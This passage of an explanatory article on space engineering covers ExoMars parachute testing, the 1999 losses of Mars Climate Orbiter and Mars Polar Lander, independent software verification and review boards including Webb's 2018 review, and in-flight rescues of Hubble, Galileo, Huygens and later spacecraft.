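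Inspection pointed to friction as the lines and canopy left the bag. ESA redesigned the bags and turned to JPL, which had a rig that could pull a parachute from its bag at high speed on the ground. The rig could not show how a canopy inflates in thin air, but engineers could repeat tests on it quickly, whereas a balloon crew may wait weeks for suitable weather. In November 2020 the redesigned parachutes opened on schedule over Oregon, but ESA's *ExoMars parachute testing moves forward* reports four tears in the smaller canopy and one in the larger, a second problem that emerged once the friction was removed. The tears apparently formed in the first moments of inflation.

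ESA also ordered backup parachutes from Airborne Systems, the American company that had made Perseverance's. In June 2021 Airborne's 15-metre canopy was undamaged in a drop test, according to ESA's *First high-altitude drop test success for ExoMars parachute*. The 35-metre canopy, from the Italian company Arescosmo, tore after its pilot parachute detached unexpectedly, but a reinforcing ring of Kevlar stopped the tear. Engineers changed the attachment and replaced the Kevlar on two rings with nylon, which stretches more like the surrounding fabric. On the next two flights, large canopies from both companies worked and had only tears of 1 to 2 cm, according to ESA's *Double drop test success for ExoMars parachutes* (2021).

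After Russia invaded Ukraine, ESA's 2022 launch was cancelled and the parachutes went into storage. On 7 July 2025, ESA tested the system again in northern Sweden to check whether it had deteriorated. A dummy capsule dropped from 29 km fell freely for about 20 seconds, almost reached the speed of sound, and landed safely under both parachutes. In ESA's *ExoMars parachutes ready for martian deployment*, the engineer Luca Ferracina says the combination of speed and air density was "exactly the same" as on Mars.

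That cannot be true when the first parachute opens. Schiaparelli's opened at 1,730 km/h, or about Mach 2, and the rover's will open at nearly the same speed. Above Earth, Mach 2 is roughly 600 metres per second. Even without air resistance, a capsule would have to fall about 18 km (600²/(2 × 9.8) metres) to reach that speed, and by then it would be in far denser air. ESA described the June 2021 test of the smaller parachute as supersonic, but that drop also began at 29 km. The tests are good evidence that the parachutes leave their bags, open in the right order and bear the expected load, but they provide little evidence about how hard the first one will shake the capsule at Mach 2.

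For that, the mission has to rely on parachute models and on guidance software that can tolerate the shaking. The board's advice for the rover focused on both. It recommended that JPL check the parachute model with its own tools and that the guidance make full use of the mission's two inertial units. It also suggested ignoring the units' readings while the parachute opens, if necessary.

NASA has since contracted SpaceX to launch the rover on a Falcon Heavy no earlier than late 2028 (Wicho (2026), *Un Falcon Heavy lanzará el rover europeo Rosalind Franklin hacia Marte*). It is the fourth rocket chosen for the mission. The Spanish company Sener has built new landing legs and scheduled their final tests for 1 October 2026 in the desert of Almería (M. C. C. (2026), *From Almeria to Mars*). The legs will join the spacecraft in 2027 (ESA's *Martian legs inspection*). A full-size twin of the rover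 has practised driving off its platform more than 20 times in simulated Martian gravity (ESA's *ExoMars rover twin rehearses first drive* (2026)).

The heat shields were in Bordeaux in December 2026. According to ESA's *Mars reentry*, final assembly is due in Turin at the beginning of 2027 and the landing in 2030. The landing will be ESA's first attempt at a rocket-powered descent to the Martian surface since Schiaparelli, and no ESA lander has yet completed one.

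## The Mars losses of 1999 and independent checking

After Schiaparelli crashed, ESA's board of inquiry recommended that JPL, an outside organisation, check the parachute model for the next lander. JPL had learned the value of outside checks in 1999, when it lost two Mars spacecraft in ten weeks. Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, reached the planet on 23 September, and Mars Polar Lander followed on 3 December. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both. In each case, someone on the project had seen evidence of the fault while there was still time to act.

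### Pounds and newtons

Mars Climate Orbiter had a solar array on only one side, so the slight pressure of sunlight kept turning it. Its reaction wheels had to spin faster and faster to hold it steady, and it periodically fired small thrusters so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path, which the navigators had to allow for.

A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is the force multiplied by the time it acts. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote its results in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the program recorded an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, and the navigation software understated its effect by a factor of 4.45.

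The spacecraft weighed 629 kg at launch. An impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds would change its speed by 7.1 millimetres per second, but the navigation software would count only 1.6. Ignoring gravity, the missing 5.5 millimetres per second would produce a position error of about 47 km over 100 days.

The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). The original plan was to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. Engineers dropped the daily flip without telling the navigators.

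For the first four months, formatting errors made the files unusable, so the navigators relied on emails telling them when the thrusters had fired and estimated the effects themselves. Within about a week of switching to the files in April 1999, they could see that the data understated the thrusters' effect. They could not tell by how much, because they measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line.

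The navigators had two cross-checks. They calculated the path from Doppler data, distance measurements and both together. The path from Doppler data alone was consistently closer to Mars, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The spacecraft also calculated the velocity changes itself, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. They raised their concerns by email instead of through the formal system for reporting anomalies.

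| When the team made the estimate | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | 110 km |
| After the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The team thought the spacecraft could survive down to 80 km, so even the last altitude estimate before arrival looked survivable. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had prepared or tested one, and the commands already running on board left no time to load and check it.

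On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers. By 29 September the team had found the units error. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, called it a "simple error" that JPL had been unable to recognise and correct. An end-to-end test of the ground software might have revealed the error before launch, but the board found no sign that anyone had run one.

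### A touchdown signal that stayed in memory

Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent because the project had decided not to spend money on anything that did not directly help it land safely. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) called this decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme. Without data, the investigators did not expect to find a probable cause, but they found a software fault that would very likely have destroyed the lander.

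Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or they might tip the lander over. The computer read each sensor 100 times a second and registered a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. It was supposed to ignore the sensors until the lander was 40 metres above the ground.

The legs opened while the lander was still kilometres up, under its parachute. The fault then worked as follows:

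1. The jolt of a leg snapping open makes its sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second. If the signal covers two readings, the software stores "touchdown".
2. The signal stops, but the software does not clear the stored value.
3. At 40 metres, the software checks for broken sensors by looking for any that already signal contact. The sensor now reads correctly, so it passes.
4. The software finds a healthy sensor and a stored touchdown, and shuts down the engines.

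At that point the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. After falling the last 40 metres in Martian gravity, it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.71 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4. Engineers later fixed the fault in the software of a similar lander, planned for 2001, by adding one line of code that clears the stored value at every reading.

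A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds cannot cover two readings, and one longer than 20 always does. Between those lengths, the chance rises with duration, from 20 percent for a 12-millisecond signal to 60 percent for a 16-millisecond one. In two thermal vacuum chamber tests of the 2001 lander's legs described by JPL, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so either would have shut down the engines.

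### Five missed chances

The requirements for the whole lander said that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was just above the ground. Engineers left that sentence out when they copied the lander's requirements into the software requirements. Testers check software against its written requirements, so nobody tested for this one. Even the original sentence did not mention the reason for the rule, which was false signals from the legs.

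On 16 June 1997, a leg test produced the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent, and nobody raised the problem.

In June 1998, technicians opened the legs of the complete lander with the flight software running. An error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected, so the computer received no signals. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads, and the sensors registered contact. This showed that the sensors could detect a landing, but the technicians did not open the legs again, so they did not discover that the sensors also responded to that movement.

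Engineers tested the software with a sensor that was permanently on. The software correctly ignored that sensor, which gave them confidence in the design, but they never tested a signal that came and went. In January 2000, an engineer working on the 2001 lander found the fault by accident after pressing the button that simulated touchdown too early and releasing it. The engines shut down later in the test.

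JPL came very close to finding the flaw before the landing. After losing the orbiter, it assembled more than 50 senior experts to draw up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could cause it. The tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. They issued their final report two days before the landing.

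The board considered six other causes plausible, including rough ground and loss of control while the engines were firing. Nobody can show that the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres, but if it was, the software fault almost certainly destroyed it.

### Two spacecraft for the price of one

Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, led a wider review of NASA's Mars missions. The review's report, *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), compares the two spacecraft with Mars Pathfinder, which landed successfully in 1997. The figures are development costs in millions of 1999 dollars.

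| | Pathfinder | Climate Orbiter and Polar Lander together |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Science and instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Young's team estimated that the two missions were underfunded by at least 30 percent. The budget, the launch date, the rocket and the scientific goals were all fixed, so managers who ran short could only take more risk.

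JPL supervised the contractor, Lockheed Martin, with about ten people. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many important technical areas each depended on one person, with no colleague to question the work. After launch, one navigator and a team leader handled the orbiter's navigation, in a group that was also running two other missions. Navigators had not attended the main design reviews, and the board that investigated the orbiter's loss found a widespread belief that orbiting Mars was routine.

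The project held many reviews, and according to JPL, reviewers raised most of the technical issues that later worried the board. But the project's own flight system manager chaired every subsystem review, and the project usually closed concerns based on Lockheed Martin's answers, without an independent check. The board recommended that outsiders chair such reviews, and that projects send each answer back to the person who raised the concern, who could object to senior managers but could not veto the project's decision.

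Harwood (2000), in *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures*, quotes NASA's science chief, Ed Weiler, as saying the agency had asked JPL to "do the impossible". Weiler defended NASA's record by pointing out that 97 percent of the space hardware it had launched since 1992, measured by cost, had succeeded. Measuring by cost gives large missions more weight. Young's team examined six of JPL's low-cost deep space missions, and three had failed. The third failure was Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander and were never heard from. JPL and NASA managers had approved cancelling an impact test of a complete, powered probe.

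### NASA's independent software analysts

The orbiter's board could not tell whether anyone had carried out independent verification and validation (IV&V) on the ground software. NASA already had an IV&V programme, which it had established in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission and the National Research Council had urged the agency to strengthen independent checks on safety.

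Engineers distinguish three kinds of independence. Analysts have technical independence if they choose their own methods and form their own understanding of the problem. They have managerial independence if they report to someone other than the developer's managers and decide for themselves what to examine. They have financial independence if the developer cannot cut their budget, as a project under pressure could otherwise do to save money.

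NASA requires IV&V for its largest projects and for some smaller ones with important payloads, and its head of safety can add others. The analysts cannot study all the software equally closely, so they rank its functions by the harm a failure would do and the likelihood of a mistake, then concentrate on the riskiest.

Independent analysts ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it should not, and how it will respond when something goes wrong. In the case of Mars Polar Lander, for example, an analyst who traces each requirement from the spacecraft down to the software should notice that the sentence about ignoring the sensors has disappeared. An analyst reading the code looks for stored values that the program never clears. An analyst reviewing the tests looks for abnormal inputs that they leave out, such as a signal that lasts 25 milliseconds.

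The value of this work is hard to estimate. The number of defects that analysts report is weak evidence, because the developers might have found many of them later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that IV&V costs $5 million and finds 100 defects, 90 of which the developers would have caught eventually at an extra cost of $20,000 each. Finding those 90 early saves $1.8 million. If each of the other ten had a 0.5 percent chance of destroying a $200 million spacecraft, finding them is worth about $10 million. IV&V is then worth more than it costs, but this result depends on the 0.5 percent figure, which nobody can measure. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the total benefit would be only about $3.8 million, less than the cost of IV&V.

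IV&V analysts who compare software with its requirements can miss an error in the requirements themselves or in the assumptions behind them, as with Schiaparelli. The ranking of software by criticality can also be wrong. The orbiter's staff, for example, had not recognised that the thruster program was critical to the mission. Experiments with independently written programs have also shown that people working separately can make the same mistakes.

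### Standing review boards

Standing review boards look at the whole project, including its hardware, budget and schedule. Their members are specialists from other parts of NASA, other agencies, industry and universities who have no role in the project. The boards are called standing because each follows a project through most of its life, so its members can check whether the team dealt with earlier concerns. Young's team had recommended in 2000 that review panels keep the same members throughout a project.

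The board reports at a series of life-cycle reviews. The first reviews cover the requirements and the overall concept. At the preliminary design review, the board assesses whether the design can meet the requirements within the budget. At the critical design review, it checks whether the design is complete enough to build. Later reviews take place before the team assembles the full system and before operations begin.

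These boards only advise. The project manager decides how to respond, and senior NASA officials decide at set points whether the project may continue. A board that could order changes would share responsibility for the design and so be less able to judge it independently. But an advisory board can only help if managers are willing to listen.

### Webb's outside review in 2018

Webb had a standing review board, but NASA asked for a separate review in April 2018 after a series of mistakes at Northrop Grumman. Technicians had cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent and damaged pressure sensors by applying too much voltage. During the review, fasteners came loose from the sunshield covers.

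NASA chose Young to lead the ten-member Independent Review Board. Two other members, Maria Zuber and Steven Battel, had also taken part in the Mars reviews of 2000. NASA gave the board two months to examine everything that could affect the mission's success through its first six months in space. The board heard presentations from the project and interviewed selected staff at various levels without attributing what they said.

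In the report, which NASA (2018) published with its response, the board writes that no problem was small during Webb's assembly and testing. The parts depended on one another so closely that a very small human error could delay the project by months and cost tens of millions of dollars. Gizmodo lists the board's five kinds of problem as human error, embedded problems, lack of experience, excessive optimism and the complexity of the system. Embedded problems are faults already built into the hardware that inspections and tests have missed.

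Young (2018), in *Testimony to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology*, told Congress that NASA had to carry out all 32 of the board's recommendations to give Webb the best chance of success. The board wanted clearer procedures, better training and proof that each worker could do the assigned task. It wanted the engineers responsible for each part of the design to stay until the telescope was working in space, and it wanted employees to feel free to stop work if the pace or a procedure seemed dangerous. It also asked for a search of drawings, manufacturing records and hardware for embedded problems.

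NASA accepted the intent of every recommendation. It moved the launch from May 2020 to 30 March 2021 and raised the estimated cost of the whole mission to $9.66 billion. The delay added about $837 million to the development cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If NASA can overcome human error and other problems* (2018). Most of that increase came from the problems and the extra time rather than from the review.

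The board returned several months later to check what NASA had done, and its verdicts are in NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Review Board Assessment Report* (2019). Northrop Grumman had updated 191 procedures and provided 5,600 hours of training. Auditors had examined 832 drawings for fasteners that might work loose and found 19 that departed from the company's standard practice. They found that a stud in the sunshield's release devices had received the wrong heat treatment, but it passed a strength test and the project kept it. They also checked the repair of the loose screws and found omissions. Engineers corrected a model, calculated more realistic loads and ran more tests.

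The search found no catastrophic mistakes. The auditors left out the propulsion system, the electronics and the telescope itself because other reviewers or tests had already covered them. The board thought a hidden fault in the telescope was unlikely but still wanted an audit.

It rated two responses "inadequate", one about the reporting structure and the other about the rocket, which ESA was providing. The board wanted NASA's launch specialists to be as accountable for this launch as for American ones, but they refused, and at least one member of the board thought NASA's compromise was good enough. A response of "agree" could also change later. In 2018 NASA said it was planning practice runs with a stand-in for Webb at the launch site, but by 2019 the project had decided not to build one. The board expected this to cause delays but not to endanger the mission.

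### What outside reviewers cannot do

Reviewers mostly see what a project shows them. The experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander asked about the right failure but accepted a wrong description of the software. A new test of the legs would have been much better evidence than another presentation. Webb's auditors went further by examining drawings and inspection records.

Reviews also take up the time of the people who know the project best. Webb's board did its work when the project was busiest. When the board asked for more scrutiny of the rocket, NASA replied that a well-meant assessment in the wrong area could distract the whole team. That concern is reasonable, but it is a reason to choose reviews carefully, not to omit them. Mars Polar Lander's staff were already working 60-hour weeks, but the missing check, opening three legs again, would have been short.

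Schedule pressure can outweigh a board's advice, especially when the launch date depends on the positions of the planets. Young's team told NASA in 2000 that readiness must come before a launch window, but missing a window to Mars means waiting 26 months. Webb could launch at almost any time of year, so NASA could immediately give its engineers another ten months. Boards can also misjudge schedules. Young saw a "very high probability" of launching Webb by March 2021 if NASA carried out the recommendations rigorously, but it launched that December, after delays from the pandemic and other causes.

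In a note added to its 2018 announcement, NASA said its science managers believed the review had made success more likely. They may well be right, since the audit led to corrections, but nobody can know whether Webb would have failed without those corrections.

Independent checking also depends on having enough experienced people outside the project. In 2025 nearly 4,000 of NASA's roughly 18,000 employees took offers to leave, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by about a quarter. Congress later rejected most of the cut, but the departures left fewer experienced people to build spacecraft or to check those built by others.

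## Repairs after launch: Hubble, Galileo, Huygens and later rescues

Some faults get past every test and review, and engineers discover them only in space. Whether they can still save the mission depends mostly on what still works. They need a radio link to find out what happened and to send commands, enough power to keep the spacecraft running, and time to diagnose the fault correctly. The spacecraft also needs another way to do its job, using, for example, a reprogrammable computer, a second antenna or unused fuel.

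A "safe mode" gives engineers time to respond to a serious fault. When the onboard computer detects one, it switches off nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. A spacecraft in orbit or cruising between planets can often wait for weeks, but a lander can't wait during its descent. Schiaparelli hit the ground about two minutes after its gyroscope saturated, and a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth. Any means of recovery during a landing must therefore already be on board, like Perseverance's backup landing program.

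### Correcting Hubble's vision

Hubble took blurred pictures, but astronauts could reach it in orbit. To build a correction, designers needed to know the mirror's true shape. If they got it wrong, the new optics would be faulty too. They could calculate the shape from the blurred images of stars or from the faulty null corrector, and Burrows reported that both methods gave the same result.

The remedy was to add small mirrors with the opposite error. Sky at Night Magazine's *What was wrong with Hubble's mirror, and how was it fixed?* describes COSTAR, a Ball Aerospace device whose mechanical arms moved ten coin-sized mirrors in front of the older instruments. A new camera, originally a spare, had its own correction built in.

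Burrows calculated that each point on a correcting mirror had to line up with the matching point on the primary to within 1 percent of the beam's diameter. The path error grows as the fourth power of the distance from the centre and reaches 4.5 micrometres at the edge, so it rises there at 4 × 4.5, or 18 micrometres per mirror radius. A shift of 1 percent of the diameter, or 0.02 of the radius, therefore leaves an error of about 0.36 micrometres at the edge. That is more than half a wavelength of red light, although refocusing and repointing would remove part of it.

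The space shuttle Endeavour took off on 2 December 1993. In five spacewalks totalling 35 hours, two pairs of astronauts installed COSTAR and the camera. They also replaced gyroscopes and the wobbling solar arrays. COSTAR took the place of the High Speed Photometer, so the repair also ended that instrument's observations.

Before the repair, about 15 percent of a star's light fell within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of its image. Afterwards the share was close to the 70 percent in the original specification. The exposure needed for a faint star against a brighter sky is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that share, so the repair reduced it by a factor of about (70/15)², or 22. Astronomers had already sharpened many images by computer, but software could not recover faint objects that the blur had left lost in the background.

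NASA could do all this because it had always planned to have astronauts maintain Hubble. According to Sky at Night Magazine, the promise of a telescope that could be kept working and up to date had helped sell the project to Congress. Instruments sat in standard bays and could slide out, so the designers of COSTAR only had to make it the size and shape of an instrument. The bays and handrails were designed for replacing worn-out parts and outdated cameras, but astronauts could also use them to correct for a misshapen mirror, which nobody had planned for.

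### Galileo's stuck antenna

Nobody could visit NASA's Galileo spacecraft to repair it after it left for Jupiter in October 1989. Its main antenna was a gold-plated mesh nearly 5 metres across, stretched over 18 ribs and designed to open like an umbrella. Controllers kept the antenna folded behind a sunshade while Galileo flew past Venus, then commanded it to open on 11 April 1991. The motors should have opened it in less than three minutes, but they stalled after 56 seconds.

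Galileo had no camera that could show the antenna, so engineers worked out its shape from other data, as *The Galileo High Gain Antenna Deployment Anomaly* (Johnson, 1994) explains. They calculated from the motor current that the drive screw had made about 5 of its 25 turns. If all the ribs had moved together, none could have opened by more than 11 degrees. But one rib was casting a shadow on a Sun sensor, so it must have opened by about 35 degrees. Tests on a spare antenna showed that three ribs stuck closed on the opposite side would explain both the motor data and the shadow. This was also consistent with the spacecraft's new wobble and its spin rate.

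Engineers traced the jam by elimination to pins that held the ribs in sockets halfway along the ribs' length. Friction alone could have held the pins only if its coefficient was greater than one. In a later NASA paper on deployment failures, Stewart blames friction and cold welding, in which bare metal surfaces bond in a vacuum. After the loss of Challenger delayed its launch, Galileo had gone back to California and then returned to Florida. Nilsen and Jansma (2013) write in *Galileo's Rocky Road to Jupiter* that its three journeys across the United States may have contributed to the failure.

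Galileo's controllers turned the spacecraft towards and away from the Sun seven times, hoping the main antenna would work the pins loose as it expanded and shrank. They swung a small antenna on a 2-metre arm against its stop six times to jolt the structure. They also pulsed the motors in time with the drive's natural oscillation, which raised the peak torque by 40 percent, but none of these attempts freed the ribs.

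Engineers could not close the antenna and try again. The motors could run backwards, but on the spacecraft they were wired only for opening. Even on the ground, people had to roll up the mesh by hand so that it wouldn't snag. Repeated attempts would also have damaged the drive. After five cycles on the spare antenna, the screw turned less than half as far as before.

While one team tried to free the antenna, another worked out how to do without it. In March 1993 the project committed to using a small antenna intended for simpler communications. The table shows how long it would take to send one picture of 800 by 800 pixels at 8 bits per pixel.

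| Link from Jupiter | Bits per second | Time for one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Main antenna, as planned | 134,400 | 38 seconds |
| Small antenna, unmodified | 10 | 5.9 days |
| Small antenna, improved link | 160 | 8.9 hours |
| The same, with the picture compressed 10 to 1 | 160 | 53 minutes |

The figure of 160 bits per second comes from Windows to the Universe's *Hearing Galileo's Whisper Across the Solar System*. Nilsen and Jansma give about 300 bits per second and say that, with compression and better coding, the link could carry as much information as an ordinary one at 4,500 bits per second, still only about 3 percent of the planned rate.

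*Optimizing the Galileo Space Communication Link* (Statman, 1994) describes how engineers improved the spacecraft's link to Earth. They could not make the transmitter stronger, so much of the improvement had to come from the ground. They combined signals from several large dishes and cut the electrical noise in the receivers at Canberra. They also gave the spacecraft a stronger error-correcting code. They could not bypass its old hardware encoder, so they put a software encoder in front of it and designed the two to work together as a single code.

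Compression helped most. Scientists had always refused to compress deep-space images with methods that discard detail, because they could not repeat the observations. This time they compared samples and accepted compression of up to 10 to 1. The programs had to run on processors from the late 1970s with less than a megabyte of memory in total.

The last step was to spread transmission over each orbit. Galileo would collect most of its data in short bursts as it passed a moon. The original link was fast enough for those bursts but would have been underused in between. In the new plan, a tape recorder stored about 100 megabytes at each encounter, and the spacecraft sent the data slowly during the rest of the orbit. This partly explains how the mission could still achieve about 70 percent of its scientific goals at a small fraction of the planned data rate, though the scientists also had to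 choose which observations mattered most.

Galileo had some of its spare capability by luck. During the delay after Challenger, the team had investigated a possible memory fault and decided to double the onboard memory. But the tape recorder had no backup, because designers had expected to use it only occasionally. In October 1995, two months before Galileo reached Jupiter, the recorder failed to stop while rewinding. Engineers began redesigning the mission again, this time without the recorder. After two weeks they found that the tape had stuck to the erase head while the drive kept turning, wearing one spot on the tape. They wound several layers of tape over the damaged section and never used that section again.

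The team changed Galileo's software in two stages. Before the spacecraft reached Jupiter, the team made only the changes needed to save the data from Galileo's atmospheric probe. After receiving that data on Earth, controllers replaced all the flight software over several weeks. According to Nilsen and Jansma, nobody had done this on a deep-space mission before.

### Huygens and the missing third of a symbol

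Galileo's fault was obvious within minutes, but ESA's Huygens probe flew for more than two years with a fault that nobody had noticed. Huygens travelled to Saturn on NASA's Cassini orbiter, launched in October 1997. It was to parachute through the atmosphere of the moon Titan while Cassini recorded its signals and relayed them to Earth. *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* (Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues, 2005) reports that the fault would have caused the loss of up to 80 or 90 percent of the data.

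Cassini was to approach the slowing probe at about 5.6 km per second, or 19 millionths of the speed of light, so the Doppler effect would raise every frequency in the signal by the same fraction. The receiver's designers had allowed for the resulting shift of about 38 kilohertz in the 2,040-megahertz radio wave. But the data would arrive faster too. Huygens transmitted about 16,400 coded symbols per second, so Cassini would receive an extra 0.3 symbols each second. The circuit that marked where one symbol ended and the next began could not reliably keep up, so it would slip by a symbol and make the data around the slip unreadable.

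The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* quotes ESA's enquiry board as saying that widening the circuit's bandwidth by less than 1 hertz would have been "more than adequate" to fix the fault. This had to be done before launch, because the bandwidth was set in firmware that nobody could change afterwards. Huygens had two radio channels, each with its own receiver on Cassini, but both receivers had the same design and so the same fault.

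The enquiry board found that nobody had written a requirement for the Doppler shift of the data. The receiver was based on one used in Earth orbit. Its Italian maker, Alenia Spazio, regarded NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as a competitor and kept the design secret, and NASA did not think it worth signing a confidentiality agreement to see it. Furniss, in Flight International, quotes the board's view that the teams would probably have found the problem in time if anyone had asked what the Doppler effect would do to the data.

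Engineers had fed Doppler-shifted signals through the equipment on the ground. A fully realistic test would have required taking apart some of the communications hardware and then recertifying the spacecraft, and managers decided the risk did not justify the cost. ESA's *Huygens communications package under investigation* (2000) says the project verified the link with a mix of analysis and testing that never isolated the critical parameter.

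After launch, engineers rehearsed Huygens's descent about every six months. Clausen, Hassan and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Huygens Probe System Design* that these checks were designed to follow the real sequence as closely as possible. The probe passed, but it was still attached to Cassini and sent its data through a cable, so there was no relative motion and therefore no Doppler shift.

Boris Smeds, a radio engineer at ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, wanted to test the link by sending signals from Earth. ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* (2005) reports that the mission's managers first rejected the test as unnecessary and too complex. Smeds found that NASA's ground stations already had nearly all the equipment, and resubmitted the plan six months later. The approved version used only a plain radio tone, which would not have revealed the fault. Smeds argued for adding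 simulated data, and the change was accepted because it was easy to make.

In February 2000 engineers used a NASA antenna at Goldstone, California, to imitate the probe's signal. The receivers worked well when the signal had no Doppler shift but lost data when the shift was realistic. It took until September to persuade everyone in Europe that the problem was real. ESA had kept a working copy of the probe in Darmstadt, and engineers used it to reproduce the fault. A second in-flight test in February 2001 let them compare the copy with the real receivers and calibrate a mathematical model of the fault.

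Since they could not change the receiver, they changed the signal that would reach it. A joint task force of 40 people considered slower data rates and padding the data with zeros, but neither was enough, so they had Cassini pass Titan at a distance of 60,000 km instead of 1,200 km. This reduced the Doppler shift, which depends only on motion along the line between the two spacecraft. If Cassini flew a straight path at 5.6 km per second, it would still have about 40,000 km to go two hours before its closest approach. On the old path, it would be heading almost directly for Titan, so nearly all its speed would contribute to the shift, while on the new one it would be aiming well to the side, and only about 3 km per second would contribute. The shift would therefore fall from 19 parts per million to 10.

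Cassini's tour of Saturn's moons had taken years to plan, so rather than start again, the navigators added an extra orbit at the beginning and then rejoined the old route. Cassini had enough fuel for this because accurate navigation had left part of its allowance for corrections unused. Engineers also switched Huygens on four hours early because the clock that set its data rate ran closer to the right frequency when warm.

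Huygens landed on 14 January 2005. Cassini received every packet from the planned mission on one channel, along with about 70 minutes of extra data from the surface. It received nothing on the other channel because of a mistake in the commands sent to Cassini. The probe's camera had divided its pictures between the two channels, so half of them were lost.

Nobody could send commands to Huygens during its last three weeks, after it had separated from Cassini. The repair was possible only because Smeds had found the fault while Cassini's path could still be changed.

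### Lucy, Juice, Voyager 1 and Swift

Later teams have used the same few resources. NASA's Lucy, bound for asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, failed to fully open one of its two round solar arrays after its launch in October 2021. In 2022 controllers ran the main and backup motors together to pull harder on the cord that opens the array, and got it to between 353 and 357 degrees of a full circle. It never latched, but it was stable and produced enough power, so the team stopped trying.

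In April 2023, a stuck pin kept the 16-metre radar antenna on ESA's Jupiter probe Juice from unfolding. Controllers shook the spacecraft with its thrusters and turned the antenna towards the Sun to warm it. The antenna moved but did not come free until May, when they fired a release device in the jammed bracket. The device was meant to release another section of the antenna, but its jolt shifted the pin.

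Voyager 1 had been flying for 46 years when it began sending unreadable data in November 2023. The carrier signal still arrived, so the team knew the radio worked. In March 2024 a command made the computer transmit its memory, and engineers traced the fault to a single failed chip. No other part of the memory had room for all the lost code, so they split it up, stored the pieces in different places and corrected every reference between them. Each attempt took about 45 hours because signals took 22.5 hours each way. Readable data came back in April.

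NASA's attempt to save its Swift telescope failed. Swift had studied gamma-ray bursts since 2004, but high solar activity had thickened the upper atmosphere, and the added drag was lowering the telescope's orbit. Smith (2026) reports in *Farewell Swift* that in September 2025 NASA gave the company Katalyst Space a $30 million contract to raise the orbit. Katalyst's LINK spacecraft launched on 3 July 2026. It was supposed to grip Swift, which had no fittings for the purpose, but the mission never reached that stage. A thruster valve stopped responding and set LINK spinning, and then a power switch failed. Foust (2026) reports in *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* that LINK lost two of its three reaction wheels. Engineers steadied it with thrusters, but NASA and Katalyst gave up the rescue on 19 August. Swift burned up over Indonesia on 4 November.

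NASA (2026) says the attempt provided valuable experience for future servicing missions, which is plausible. But a rescue craft is itself a new spacecraft and can have its own faults, as LINK did. Because Swift's orbit was falling, Katalyst had about nine months to prepare, less time than Hubble's repair crew spent training.

### Rescues are easier to remember

Engineers and journalists write more about rescues than about losses that nobody could do anything about, because such losses leave less to tell. In August 1993, while astronauts were training to repair Hubble, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to reach Mars. Controllers had switched off its transmitter as planned while it pressurised its fuel tanks, and they never heard from it again. They had no data from the failure, so they could not diagnose the fault, let alone fix it.

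This selection distorts any estimate of how often recovery works. Suppose 20 spacecraft suffer a stuck antenna or panel and engineers save eight of them. If all eight become well-known case studies but only two of the 12 losses do, a reader who counts the known cases will estimate a success rate of 80 percent, when the actual rate is 40 percent.

Comparisons between similar faults are less misleading. *Deployables Failures* (Rivera, 2021) describes Intelsat New Dawn, a communications satellite launched in 2011, on which sunshields obstructed two antennas. One antenna had a motor, and controllers moved it up and down until it came free. The other had a spring that could push only one way, and it stayed stuck even after controllers shook the whole satellite. In April 1991, four days before Galileo's antenna jammed, an antenna on the Gamma Ray Observatory failed to open while the observatory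 was beside the space shuttle that had carried it up. An astronaut went outside and shook the antenna loose.

The successful repairs also depended partly on luck. Cassini had fuel left over, and Galileo had twice the memory of its original design. If either spacecraft had been built and flown exactly to plan, its engineers could have diagnosed the problem correctly but saved much less of the mission.

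### The price of being repairable

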